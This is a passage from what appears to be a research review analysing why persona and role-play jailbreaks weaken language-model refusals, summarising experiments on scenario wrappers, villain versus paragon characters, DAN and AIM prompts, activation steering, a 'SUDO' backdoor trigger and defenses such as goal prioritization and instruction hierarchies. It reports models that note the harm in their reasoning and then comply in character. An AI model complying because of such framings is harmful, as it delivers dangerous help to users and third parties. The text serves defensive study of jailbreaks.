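With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to a prompt that had answer instructions but no persona raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points. Adding answer instructions to a prompt that had the scenario but no persona raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to a prompt that had both other parts raised it by a further 12.4 points.

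The scenario and the answer instructions had much more effect together than their separate effects would predict. If each had multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by the same factor with or without the other, the rates in the table imply that the two together would have produced harmful answers to about 35% of the requests. The observed rate was 65.8%. This gap would be expected if safety training covered each part but not the combination. Competing objectives could also produce it, because the scenario gives the model a reason to follow the answer instructions. For example, an instruction to write a detailed tactical breakdown makes more sense in a military briefing than after a bare question.

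The 12.4-point increase also understates how much a persona can raise harmful compliance. Most requests already got harmful answers before Chowdhury and colleagues added the persona, leaving less room for an increase. In the three-model data, adding the persona to prompts that had only the scenario raised harmful compliance by 31.2 points. All their personas were professionals, so the results give little indication of how much a villain or an unrestricted AI like DAN would add.

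The scoring is also uncertain. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain. If every uncertain label and every "neither" label had been wrong in the least favorable way, the scenario would still have added 9.9 points and the answer instructions 17.9, but the persona's effect could have been negative.

A small exploratory test on Llama suggests that the professional framing accounts for much of these prompts' success. Chowdhury and colleagues told the model either to carry out an activity in the scenario or to analyze it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Llama refused all 32 requests when told to carry out the activity, but when told to analyze it, gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of them, depending on the wording. Such prompts may work by making the request look like legitimate analysis, unlike the role-play in which the old burglar agrees to teach his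 apprentice.

### Restoring refusals from inside the model

To test whether the weak signal at the start of the reply contributes to harmful answers, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations there without changing the prompt. In one experiment, they added back the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts. With the best settings, this restored refusal to 100% of the wrapped requests. But they built and tested the edit on the same requests and searched many layers and strengths for the best result. The edit also failed for Qwen3 with the military wrapper, where the best setting raised refusal by only 0.2 points.

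Another edit, tested on requests not used to build it, shifted the activations toward their average in prompts without the scenario. In prompts with answer instructions but no persona, it reduced harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. It also raised refusal of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

An edit that restored the link between harm and refusal should not affect replies to harmless requests. This edit seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general, so it shows that the start of the reply influences refusal, but not that the original link was broken. However, the 87.4 points overstate how much help users would lose. With the military wrapper, only 9.3% of Gemma's replies to harmless requests were useful before the edit. Afterwards, about 44% were useful because many of the refusals included a helpful alternative.

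A narrower edit by Chowdhury and colleagues was more selective. They ran Llama on each request, harmful or harmless, without the scenario, recorded the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), and inserted them into the run of the same request with the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. The scenario therefore seems to disrupt information about the particular request that would otherwise lead to refusal. One would expect this if the model still recognizes the harmful request but that recognition no longer leads to refusal.

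Even so, the harmless requests are an imperfect control. Before this edit, only 14.3% of Llama's replies to them were useful, and the judge labelled 31.4% as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the model drifted into harmful content or the judge made mistakes. If the wrapper turns even harmless requests into prompts for attack reports, RT could fall partly because the harmless cases resemble the harmful ones.

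### Models that note the risk and comply

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers a less direct way to check whether they recognize the harm. Reasoning alone does not prevent these jailbreaks. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 91.6% of the wrapped AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode on and 97.4% with it off.

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning itself. Their benchmark, MD-Trace, has 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Voldemort. They gave each character five harmful tasks that suited it and had a language model rewrite each task as a scene. They ran the resulting 400 cases on eight models.

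A judge model checked whether each model recognized in its reasoning that the request was harmful. It also looked for eight kinds of excuse, adapted from the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people justify their harmful conduct. By far the most common excuse was that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. Qin and colleagues call this "moral justification", though in Bandura's theory that term means presenting harm as serving a moral purpose. The table covers the villains and the four models whose reasoning was visible.

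| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning notes the risk | Reasoning appeals to the character | Reasoning dismisses the harm as fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% |

The overall range for noting the risk is 54% to 93%, but the top figure comes from GPT-OSS, which almost never gave a harmful answer. Among the models that usually complied, the range is 54% to 66%. Qin and colleagues also report that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified complying. This doesn't match their figures for Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning appealed to the character in 92% of cases but noted the risk in only 66%. If the percentages in the table cover the same cases, Qwen3 32B's reasoning noted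 the risk in 60% to 77% of its harmful answers and showed no sign of recognizing the harm in at least 23%.

The appeals to character are close to what competing objectives would predict, since they put the role ahead of safety. The low figures for dismissing the harm as fictional count against the idea that a story makes the danger seem unreal. But written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused an answer. Qin and colleagues hid the answers and asked a judge to predict them from the reasoning alone, and the judge was right 93.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is more than a justification after the fact. But a model often states in its reasoning what it is about to do, so a judge could predict the answer even if the stated reasons had no influence. A stronger test would be to delete the appeal to the character, let the model continue from there, and see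 whether it still complied.

### Heroes and villains

Qin and colleagues included heroes among their characters, which gives a version of the scrupulous locksmith test. Only a coverage gap predicts that a virtuous character will weaken refusals. The table shows the share of tasks that got a harmful answer without role-play and in scenes with each kind of character.

| Model | No role-play | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
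|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| CoSER 8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The rates without role-play are high partly because the tasks came from a collection of persuasive jailbreak prompts. Playing a paragon made every model in the table except CoSER more resistant to these prompts. A coverage gap can't easily explain this, because it could make a model less safe in role-play than outside it, but there is no reason it would make the model safer. Something about the character must have made refusal more likely, as the competing-objectives account predicts when the role favors refusing.

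Harmful answers increased most sharply between flawed but good characters and egoists such as Han Solo. For Qwen3 32B, the rate rose from 27.0% to 83.7%. A character who is willing to break rules for his own benefit can weaken a model's refusals even if he isn't evil.

CoSER, a model built for role-play, is the exception. Giving it only a paragon's identity lowered its rate slightly, from 3.9% to 2.0%, but rewriting the task as a scene raised the rate to 12.0%. The scene may have weakened its refusals regardless of the character, which would fit a gap in coverage.

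Since each character had its own tasks, the villains might have received easier ones. Qin and colleagues checked this on Qwen3 32B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of both sets of tasks without role-play. When they swapped the tasks, paragons gave harmful answers to 18% of the villains' tasks, and villains to 59% of the paragons' tasks. Qin and colleagues don't explain why the villains' rate was well below the one in the main experiment. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

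### Training a model to refuse in character

Qin and colleagues also built a defense, MD-Shield, that targets the step between the model noting the risk and complying. They had GPT-4 rewrite cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. In the new reasoning, the character feels an impulse to comply, considers the real-world harm and rejects the idea that staying in character requires an answer. The character then refuses in its own voice. For example, a thief might refuse out of professional pride. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 180 of these rewritten examples, mixed with harmless role-play.

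With MD-Shield, harmful answers fell from 25.8% to 8.6% on held-out cases from the paper's benchmark. On characters left out of training, they fell from 7.8% to 4.4%, but with 16 characters and five tasks each, the difference is about three cases. Two existing models trained on general safety reasoning did slightly better on the new characters, at 3.3% each. MD-Shield had a clearer advantage in staying in character when it refused. On the role-play part of SORRY-Bench, it scored 0.91 out of 1 for staying in character, while STAR-1, one of the two general models, scored 0.43. Their rates of harmful answers were similar, at 2.3% for MD-Shield and 2.7% for STAR-1.

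The improvement doesn't show what causes the jailbreaks, because the examples both teach the model to put safety ahead of the role and add harmful role-play to its training data. SafePath, another defense in the comparison, is more informative about recognition because it starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder to think about safety. The rate of harmful answers on the held-out cases was higher with the reminder (33.0%) than without it (25.8%). If the model had only failed to notice the harm, one might expect the reminder to help.

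### Which versions of the two accounts survive

Failure to recognize harmful requests can't explain role-play jailbreaks in general, but it remains a plausible explanation for some, such as the template jailbreaks that Qwen2's harm signal missed and the harmful answers that didn't mention any risk. It is most likely to apply to role-play prompts that also use persuasive wording, since such wording often kept even the Llama models from recognizing the harm.

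The format gap is also a poor general explanation, because paragons and villains appeared in the same kind of scene but had opposite effects. The gap could still exist for particular characters. Safety training may carry over well when the model plays Superman and poorly when it plays Han Solo, but this would not explain why playing Superman makes the model safer than playing no role at all.

The link gap fits the activation data well, since the contrast stays strong at the request and largely disappears before the reply. It is also consistent with the strong effect of combining the parts of a prompt, if safety training linked harm to refusal for each part alone but not for the parts combined.

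The competing objectives explanation can still hold, but only in a narrower form. Wei and colleagues attribute these jailbreaks partly to the start of the reply, because a refusal becomes unlikely once the model has begun to answer in character. But in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the refusal signal was already weak before the model produced its first word. The early words of a reply may add to the effect, but they can't be the whole cause. The results also don't fit a conflict in which the refusal signal stays at full strength and another goal outweighs it. If there is a conflict, the role and the instructions must weaken the signal while the model is still processing the prompt.

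Both the link gap and this form of conflict predict a strong harm signal, a weak refusal signal and a harmful answer. To tell them apart, researchers could measure the contrast at the start of an open model's reply to plain and role-play requests, before and after safety training. If training strengthens the contrast for plain requests but hardly changes it for role-play, the link is missing in role-play. If training strengthens it about equally for both and the model still answers in role-play, the link exists but the role is overriding it.

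## The character itself as the cause

The third explanation, the character-selection account, holds that a model learns to write as many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning makes one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. On this account, refusing harmful requests is a habit of the assistant. A role-play prompt leads the model to write as a different character, who may not share that habit. *The Assistant Axis* similarly concludes that fine-tuning moves a model toward the assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there.

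### Whether this is a rival explanation

A simple formula relates this account to the other two. Suppose that each reply to a prompt x comes from one of several characters c. The chance of a refusal is then

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(refuse | c, x).

The sum runs over all the characters. P(c | x) is the probability that the prompt brings out a given character, and P(refuse | c, x) is how often that character refuses. Suppose the assistant refuses the question about locks 99% of the time and the old burglar refuses it 5% of the time. If the role-play prompt brings out the burglar 90% of the time and the assistant the other 10%, the refusal rate is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14%.

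Competing objectives mainly explain the first factor, the burglar's 90%. Mismatched generalization mainly explains the second, because safety training taught the assistant to refuse but left the burglar at 5%. The character-selection account combines the two and adds the claim that the effect of safety training doesn't carry over from one character to another.

This claim could be false, because safety training might instead teach the model a rule about requests that it applies whichever character is speaking. The character-selection and competing-objectives accounts both predict that the scrupulous locksmith should refuse more often than the burglar.

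### A model as a mixture of behaviors

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They assume that every sentence has a score for a given behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's probability distribution over texts as

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A component doesn't have to be a single character, so P₋ could include every villain the model can play.

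A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, after a text s the odds of the ill-behaved component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Training sets the first factor and the prompt sets the second. If P₋ is much more likely than P₊ to produce the text so far, the model will probably continue as P₋ would.

The main theorem states that if α is above zero, however small, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋. It relies on two assumptions. The first is that P₋ stays bad after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The second, and more important, is that the components stay distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, each further sentence must favor P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured in log-likelihood, however long the text already is. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in reinforcement learning.)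 For any ε above zero, a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can then bring the expected score below γ + ε.

The formula implies that weakening a behavior gives little protection unless training removes it entirely. If log 1/α is 20, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt of about 4.7 sentences. These values of log 1/α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. If further training made the ill-behaved component a million times rarer, users would almost never see the behavior in ordinary conversation, but the guaranteed prompt length would rise only to about 7.5 sentences.

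Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in a chat model than in its pretrained version. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

Testing the theory required an ill-behaved component, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model, so they substituted a copy of the chat model Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They then gave the original model text sampled from this copy. The original became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to the length the theory predicted. A system message asking for good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence.

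However, disagreeableness is very different from explaining how to commit a crime, and the prompts were samples of bad behavior, whereas a role-play prompt usually describes a character and tells the model to play him. The assumption of distinguishability is also doubtful for role-play, because most fiction about villains is harmless and a well-behaved assistant writes it too. If P₊ is nearly as likely as P₋ to produce a scene in which a burglar greets his apprentice, the scene barely changes the odds between them. The other assumption would fail if a developer trained the model to refuse even when playing a villain, since P₋ would then no longer be bad after every prompt.

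Wolf and colleagues conclude that an adversarial prompt can reverse any realistic alignment process, a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem does explain how a behavior that is extremely rare in normal use can become common after a short prompt. But it applies regardless of why training left α above zero, so it can't be used to decide between competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

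### Locating the assistant among other characters

If the assistant is one character among many, a model's activations should show how it relates to the others. *The Assistant Axis* looked for these relationships in three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations over the replies that expressed each role to get one vector per role.

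These vectors varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. The roles lined up in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles the model fully adopted.

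The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. Steering two base models along it made their completions of phrases such as "My job is to" more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Base models have not been trained as assistants, so the chat assistant probably draws on helpful human characters learned in pretraining, which is an assumption of the character-selection account.

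The study also tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a question. The models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without it. Steering toward the assistant greatly reduced harmful replies, and steering away from it slightly increased them.

However, the low rate for the questions alone doesn't mean that the models refused them, because a model without the persona can also answer harmlessly. One prompt casts the model as a violent eco-extremist and asks what tactics can disrupt businesses that harm the environment. When the researchers steered Llama toward the assistant, it suggested boycotts. Steering mostly replaced harmful answers with harmless ones and slightly raised refusals in some models. The persona therefore affects whether a model answers an ambiguous question harmfully, but this is weaker evidence about jailbreaks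 that state a harmful request plainly.

A second experiment put the role and the harmful question in separate turns. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the assistant accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare when the first reply was close to the assistant.

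The new character's identity also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. In the formula, moving away from the assistant changes P(c | x), but the refusal rate also depends on how often the new character refuses.

The researchers also tried limiting how far a model could move from the assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h to

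h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. Activations above the limit stay the same, and the others move up to it. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In one conversation, Qwen still played a broker who deals in inside information, but it refused the harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. However, about two-fifths of the harmful replies remained, so either the axis captures only part of the character or something else also contributes.

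In the same conversation without capping, Qwen's activations moved back toward the assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the runs. Users often ask assistants for explanations, so a role-play jailbreak that asks for technical instructions may partly undermine itself. However, this result comes from a single conversation, and all the models in the study ran without written reasoning.

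### A feature for toxic characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a more specific signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o. To learn why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separate features (about 2.1 million here). They trained it on the base model's activations because they expected the important features to form during pretraining.

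The researchers then compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning and steered the model with those that had increased most. The strongest effect came from one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

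The feature was also strongly active on jailbreaks, especially those that assign a persona. This would be expected if persona jailbreaks make the model adopt villainous characters it learned in pretraining. But the feature may respond to villainous text in the prompt whether or not the model adopts the character. The steering experiments measured answers to questions without a jailbreak, so they don't show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to weaken the feature during a persona jailbreak and check whether the model goes back to refusing.

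Another result in the paper suggests that refusal is not so closely tied to good character. Wang and colleagues studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It scored 7% on their measure of malicious behavior because of problems in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't malicious in general. A model can evidently lose its refusals without becoming malicious in general, so a harmful answer during role-play doesn't show that the model has taken on the villain's character.

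### Models trained to be malicious

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to take on an evil character, using that character's answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. For comparison, they trained other copies on incorrect advice with no character attached.

The models trained on evil answers became much more malicious across a range of questions but kept almost all of their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no malice but lost accuracy. This suggests that the first group had learned a disposition and not just a set of errors. However, incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly malicious in the OpenAI study, so the contrast may depend on the model.

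In another experiment, the training data contained 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good answers to similar questions without it. The trained models expressed the malicious trait when the trigger was present and behaved almost normally otherwise. A few words can therefore activate a character that ordinary tests miss, much as role-play prompts do under the character-selection account.

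Su and colleagues also report that prompts matching the evil character's outlook made the models trained on evil answers much easier to jailbreak, even without role-play keywords or disguised wording. This supports the account only indirectly. Fine-tuning had taught these models the character, so it was probably much easier to bring out than a burglar character known only from pretraining. Training on harmful answers can also weaken refusal by itself, as the fine-tuning experiment in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* showed. A useful control would be a model trained to give harmful answers in an ordinary, polite voice. If the same prompts jailbroke it just as easily, the evil character would not be the cause.

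### Suppressing the persona and strengthening refusal

If selecting the wrong character were the whole cause, removing that character should restore the assistant and its refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested something close to this in Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that carries information forward through a recurrent state instead of attention. The study computed the refusal direction from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It defined the persona direction as the change in activations when the role-play wrapper was added to a harmful prompt.

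The table gives the attack success rates for a DAN prompt on Falcon-Mamba and for a stronger prompt, similar to AIM, on the transformer Mistral 7B.

| Change to the activations | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona alone barely helped on either Mistral or Falcon-Mamba, so removing the character is not enough to restore refusal. But the persona still matters, because on Falcon-Mamba suppressing it reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 12% when the researchers left refusal unchanged, and by about 65% when they also strengthened refusal. If the two changes had worked independently, the reduction would have been the same in both cases.

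The need for both changes suggests that the role-play prompt weakens the signal that leads to refusal and also adds something that works against refusal even when the signal is strong. Suppressing the persona removes only the second effect. This fits Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that little of the refusal signal remained at the start of the reply when their wrappers succeeded. The remaining signal may be too weak to produce a refusal even after the persona is suppressed.

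When a related test strengthened refusal at several layers of Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 replies opened with a refusal, up from 13. But 28 replies clearly refused and then helped anyway. The paper attributes this to the persona, which is still in the prompt and keeps influencing the reply as the model writes.

On Mistral, suppressing the persona direction while adding the refusal direction worked at the output of the attention layers, where the two directions were almost unrelated (a cosine of −0.02). In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the cosine was 0.76 and attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. When the directions are that similar, suppressing the persona also cancels much of the added refusal. An experiment that finds no benefit from suppressing a persona may therefore have accidentally removed part of the refusal signal.

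The persona direction may reflect DAN's instructions as much as his character, because it captures everything the wrapper adds, including his rules and the layout of the prompt. The 5.0% for Mistral comes from a single run. Against a different role-play prompt on the same model, both changes together reduced success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The combined method also failed on two models with other architectures, RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

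### How much the character adds to a prompt

Qin and colleagues found that paragon characters made most models safer than no role-play did, which is good evidence that the choice of character matters. But in Chowdhury and colleagues' controlled tests, adding a persona to prompts that already had a scenario and answer instructions raised harmful compliance by only 12.4 points.

A defender of the character-selection account could reply that the other parts of the prompt had already selected a character. A military briefing implies an analyst even if the prompt never mentions one, so naming him adds little. This is plausible, but it could make the account impossible to test, because its defenders could say that any text that increases harmful answers selects a more compliant character.

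The professional settings in those prompts are a more serious problem for the character-selection account. *The Assistant Axis* places analysts and consultants among the roles closest to the assistant, and finds that replies near the assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues' full professional role-play got harmful answers to most requests. If those personas were also close to the assistant, a change of character can't be the main reason the prompts worked. The assistant could do analysis that seemed legitimate without taking on another character. The account is more convincing for villains and for invented AIs like DAN, who differ much more from the assistant.

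Researchers could test this by running all eight combinations of persona, scenario and answer instructions on harmless requests and measuring how far each moves the model along the Assistant Axis. They could then check whether the combinations that move it furthest also produce the most harmful answers to harmful requests. If the scenario and answer instructions increased harmful answers without moving the model away from the assistant, those jailbreaks would need a different explanation.

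## Fixes that give harmlessness priority

If role-play jailbreaks work because other goals outweigh harmlessness, a developer should be able to stop them by ranking harmlessness first. A model that followed this ranking would refuse to play a burglar giving a lesson in burglary, even if its training had never included a burglar, because the instruction to play him would rank below harmlessness. If mismatched generalization is the cause, the ranking should help only with prompts similar to those on which the model learned to apply it.

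Wei and colleagues also predicted that more data and larger models won't remove the conflict as long as training trades safety off against other goals. They pointed out that the same kinds of attack worked on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, although some prompts needed changes. But the competing-objectives account doesn't require such a strong claim. In the log-odds example, a large enough reward for refusal overcame the conflict without changing the form of the objective.

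Ranking harmlessness above a model's other goals is stricter than rewarding it heavily. If the model weighs its goals against each other, a forceful enough prompt can still make another goal outweigh harmlessness. Under a true ranking, lower-ranked instructions never override higher ones, however forceful they are.

### Stating the ranking in the prompt

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* that jailbreaks succeed because models have not learned whether safety or helpfulness comes first. Their simplest remedy requires no training and places the user's message inside a longer prompt that tells the model to put safety above helpfulness. The prompt also includes examples of the model answering a harmless question and refusing a harmful one, and tells it to write brief "internal thoughts" about the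 request before replying.

The evaluation combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, and a trained classifier scored the replies. The table gives the attack success rates for the eight prompts that assign the model a single character. Each was paired with all 20 questions, for 160 cases per model. The safety reminder is an earlier defense that adds an instruction to avoid harmful content but doesn't rank the model's goals.

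| Model | No defense | Safety reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.8% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.4% | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 96.2% | 68.8% | 36.9% |
| Vicuna 33B | 96.2% | 80.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 11.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

Goal prioritization worked much better than the reminder on GPT-3.5 and the two larger Vicuna models, but about equally well on GPT-4 and Llama 2, so an explicit ranking isn't always necessary. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because goal prioritization also includes examples and internal thoughts, which the reminder lacks. Removing the examples raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 2.5% to 17.5%, and removing the thoughts raised it to 25.0%. The harmful example is itself a simple jailbreak attempt, so it shows the model how to handle one.

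The version without examples is the better test of the competing-objectives account. It still cut GPT-3.5's rate from 93.8% to 17.5% using only the ranking and the instruction to think first. This supports the idea that the model lacked a clear priority. It also weakens Wei and colleagues' claim about the training objective, because a few sentences in the prompt supplied much of that priority without any change in training.

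However, a ranking in the prompt is itself an instruction, so it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which role-play also exploits. Single-character attacks worked about equally well on all three undefended Vicuna models, but the defense worked far better on the largest, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to follow instructions. An attacker can also ask the model to reverse the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues added requests to put the user's questions first, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 2.5% to 5.9% for single-character prompts and from 5.0% to 16.4% for prompts with several characters.

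The results for newer models fit the negative prediction less well. Without any defense, the success rate of all 50 jailbreak prompts against GPT-4 fell from 48.3% for the June 2023 version to 11.9% for the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have changed how it trained the model to rank its goals, or it may have just added more safety data. Wei and colleagues could reply that their prediction was about kinds of attack, and that developers can always train against a fixed set of known prompts.

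### Teaching the ranking with examples

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 base models to follow a stated ranking. They paired each harmful request with two opposite instructions. The correct reply was a refusal when the instruction put safety first and a harmful answer when it put helpfulness first. They reasoned that a model trained on only one ranking might learn to refuse regardless of the instruction. In use, the developer always adds the safety-first instruction.

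The training data contained 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones, with the harmful ones placed inside jailbreak prompts. None of these jailbreak prompts appeared in the test, but most were role-play or "developer mode" prompts. This training, like Qin and colleagues' defense, could therefore have succeeded because of the ranking or because of the extra coverage of role-play. The table gives attack success rates for the 13-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training.

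| Training | One character | Several characters | Restricted wording or format | Optimized strings | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests only | 92.5% | 93.6% | 65.6% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks added | 12.5% | 19.3% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 20.3% |
| Ranking with internal thoughts | 7.5% | 6.4% | 13.1% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Ranking without internal thoughts | 10.6% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 14.4% |
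| Ranking with safety always first for harmful requests | 6.9% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

For attacks with one character, training on ordinary refusals produced 80 points of the 85-point improvement, so covering role-play in training is enough to explain most of the benefit. The full method's advantage was larger on attacks missing from training, such as restrictions on wording, but it came mainly from the internal thoughts. Without those thoughts, the model trained on the ranking did no better on wording restrictions than the model trained on refusals.

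Training on both rankings also made little difference. The model that never saw a harmful answer did about as well as the one that learned to follow opposite instructions. The first model may have learned to check each request for harm before answering, which would help even if it hadn't learned a general rule about priorities.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak prompts. Attacks on the 13-billion-parameter model then succeeded 56.8% of the time after training on refusals and 34.0% after training on the ranking. This is better evidence for priority, since this fine-tuning included no role-play. But the figures average all attacks, and only 15 of the 50 test prompts assigned characters, so the other 35 could account for the whole difference.

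### What an instruction hierarchy settles

A more common approach ranks instructions by who wrote them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

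Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of this rule. Let C_i be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, with level 1 the highest, and let B_i be the set of replies still allowed after that level. B_0 contains every possible reply. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any reply is in both sets, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

If the system message says only that the model is a helpful assistant, the burglar's lesson is compatible with it, so under the hierarchy the model should give the lesson. If the system message forbids instructions for committing crimes, it rules out the lesson before the model considers the user's message. The model should then ignore the request for the lesson, although it could still play a burglar who declines to teach.

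The hierarchy therefore resolves a role-play request only if a higher-ranked message or policy forbids the content. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, because they target behavior the model learned in training. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise treats a jailbreak as a failure of the hierarchy only if the resulting behavior conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. One solution is to give safety its own level. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with a rule that tool outputs must not override the platform's safety policy.

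Without a safety policy, an instruction hierarchy can even give the villain priority. If the developer of a storytelling app describes him in the system message, that description outranks anything the user writes. OpenAI has since added a separate level for app developers, below its own system messages, so a safety policy in OpenAI's system message would outrank the developer's description of the villain.

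Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on compatible and conflicting instructions and deliberately left out jailbreak data. They report that its robustness to jailbreaks still improved by over 30%. Two details of the study undermine the apparent explanation that the model applied a learned priority to attacks it had never seen.

First, one kind of training example taught the model to refuse when a user told it that it was now DAN, so the data did include the best-known jailbreak character. Second, the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. Under the hierarchy, the model has no reason to reject an instruction there, so something else must have caused the improvement. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The model also refused harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts more often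 after the training, which is consistent with this explanation.

Later studies found that many models don't follow the hierarchy reliably even when the conflict is harmless. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports inconsistent behavior on simple conflicts, such as when the system message and user message specify different languages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and others showed no effect of the instruction's source.

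One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 8B, usually followed the user over the system message, although its activations could be used to predict which instruction it would follow. Steering those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The study tested this on only four conflicts about format and style, and leaves open whether it would work for safety. Still, adding a safety policy to the system message may do little in a model that doesn't give system messages priority.

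### Learning the ranking without role-play

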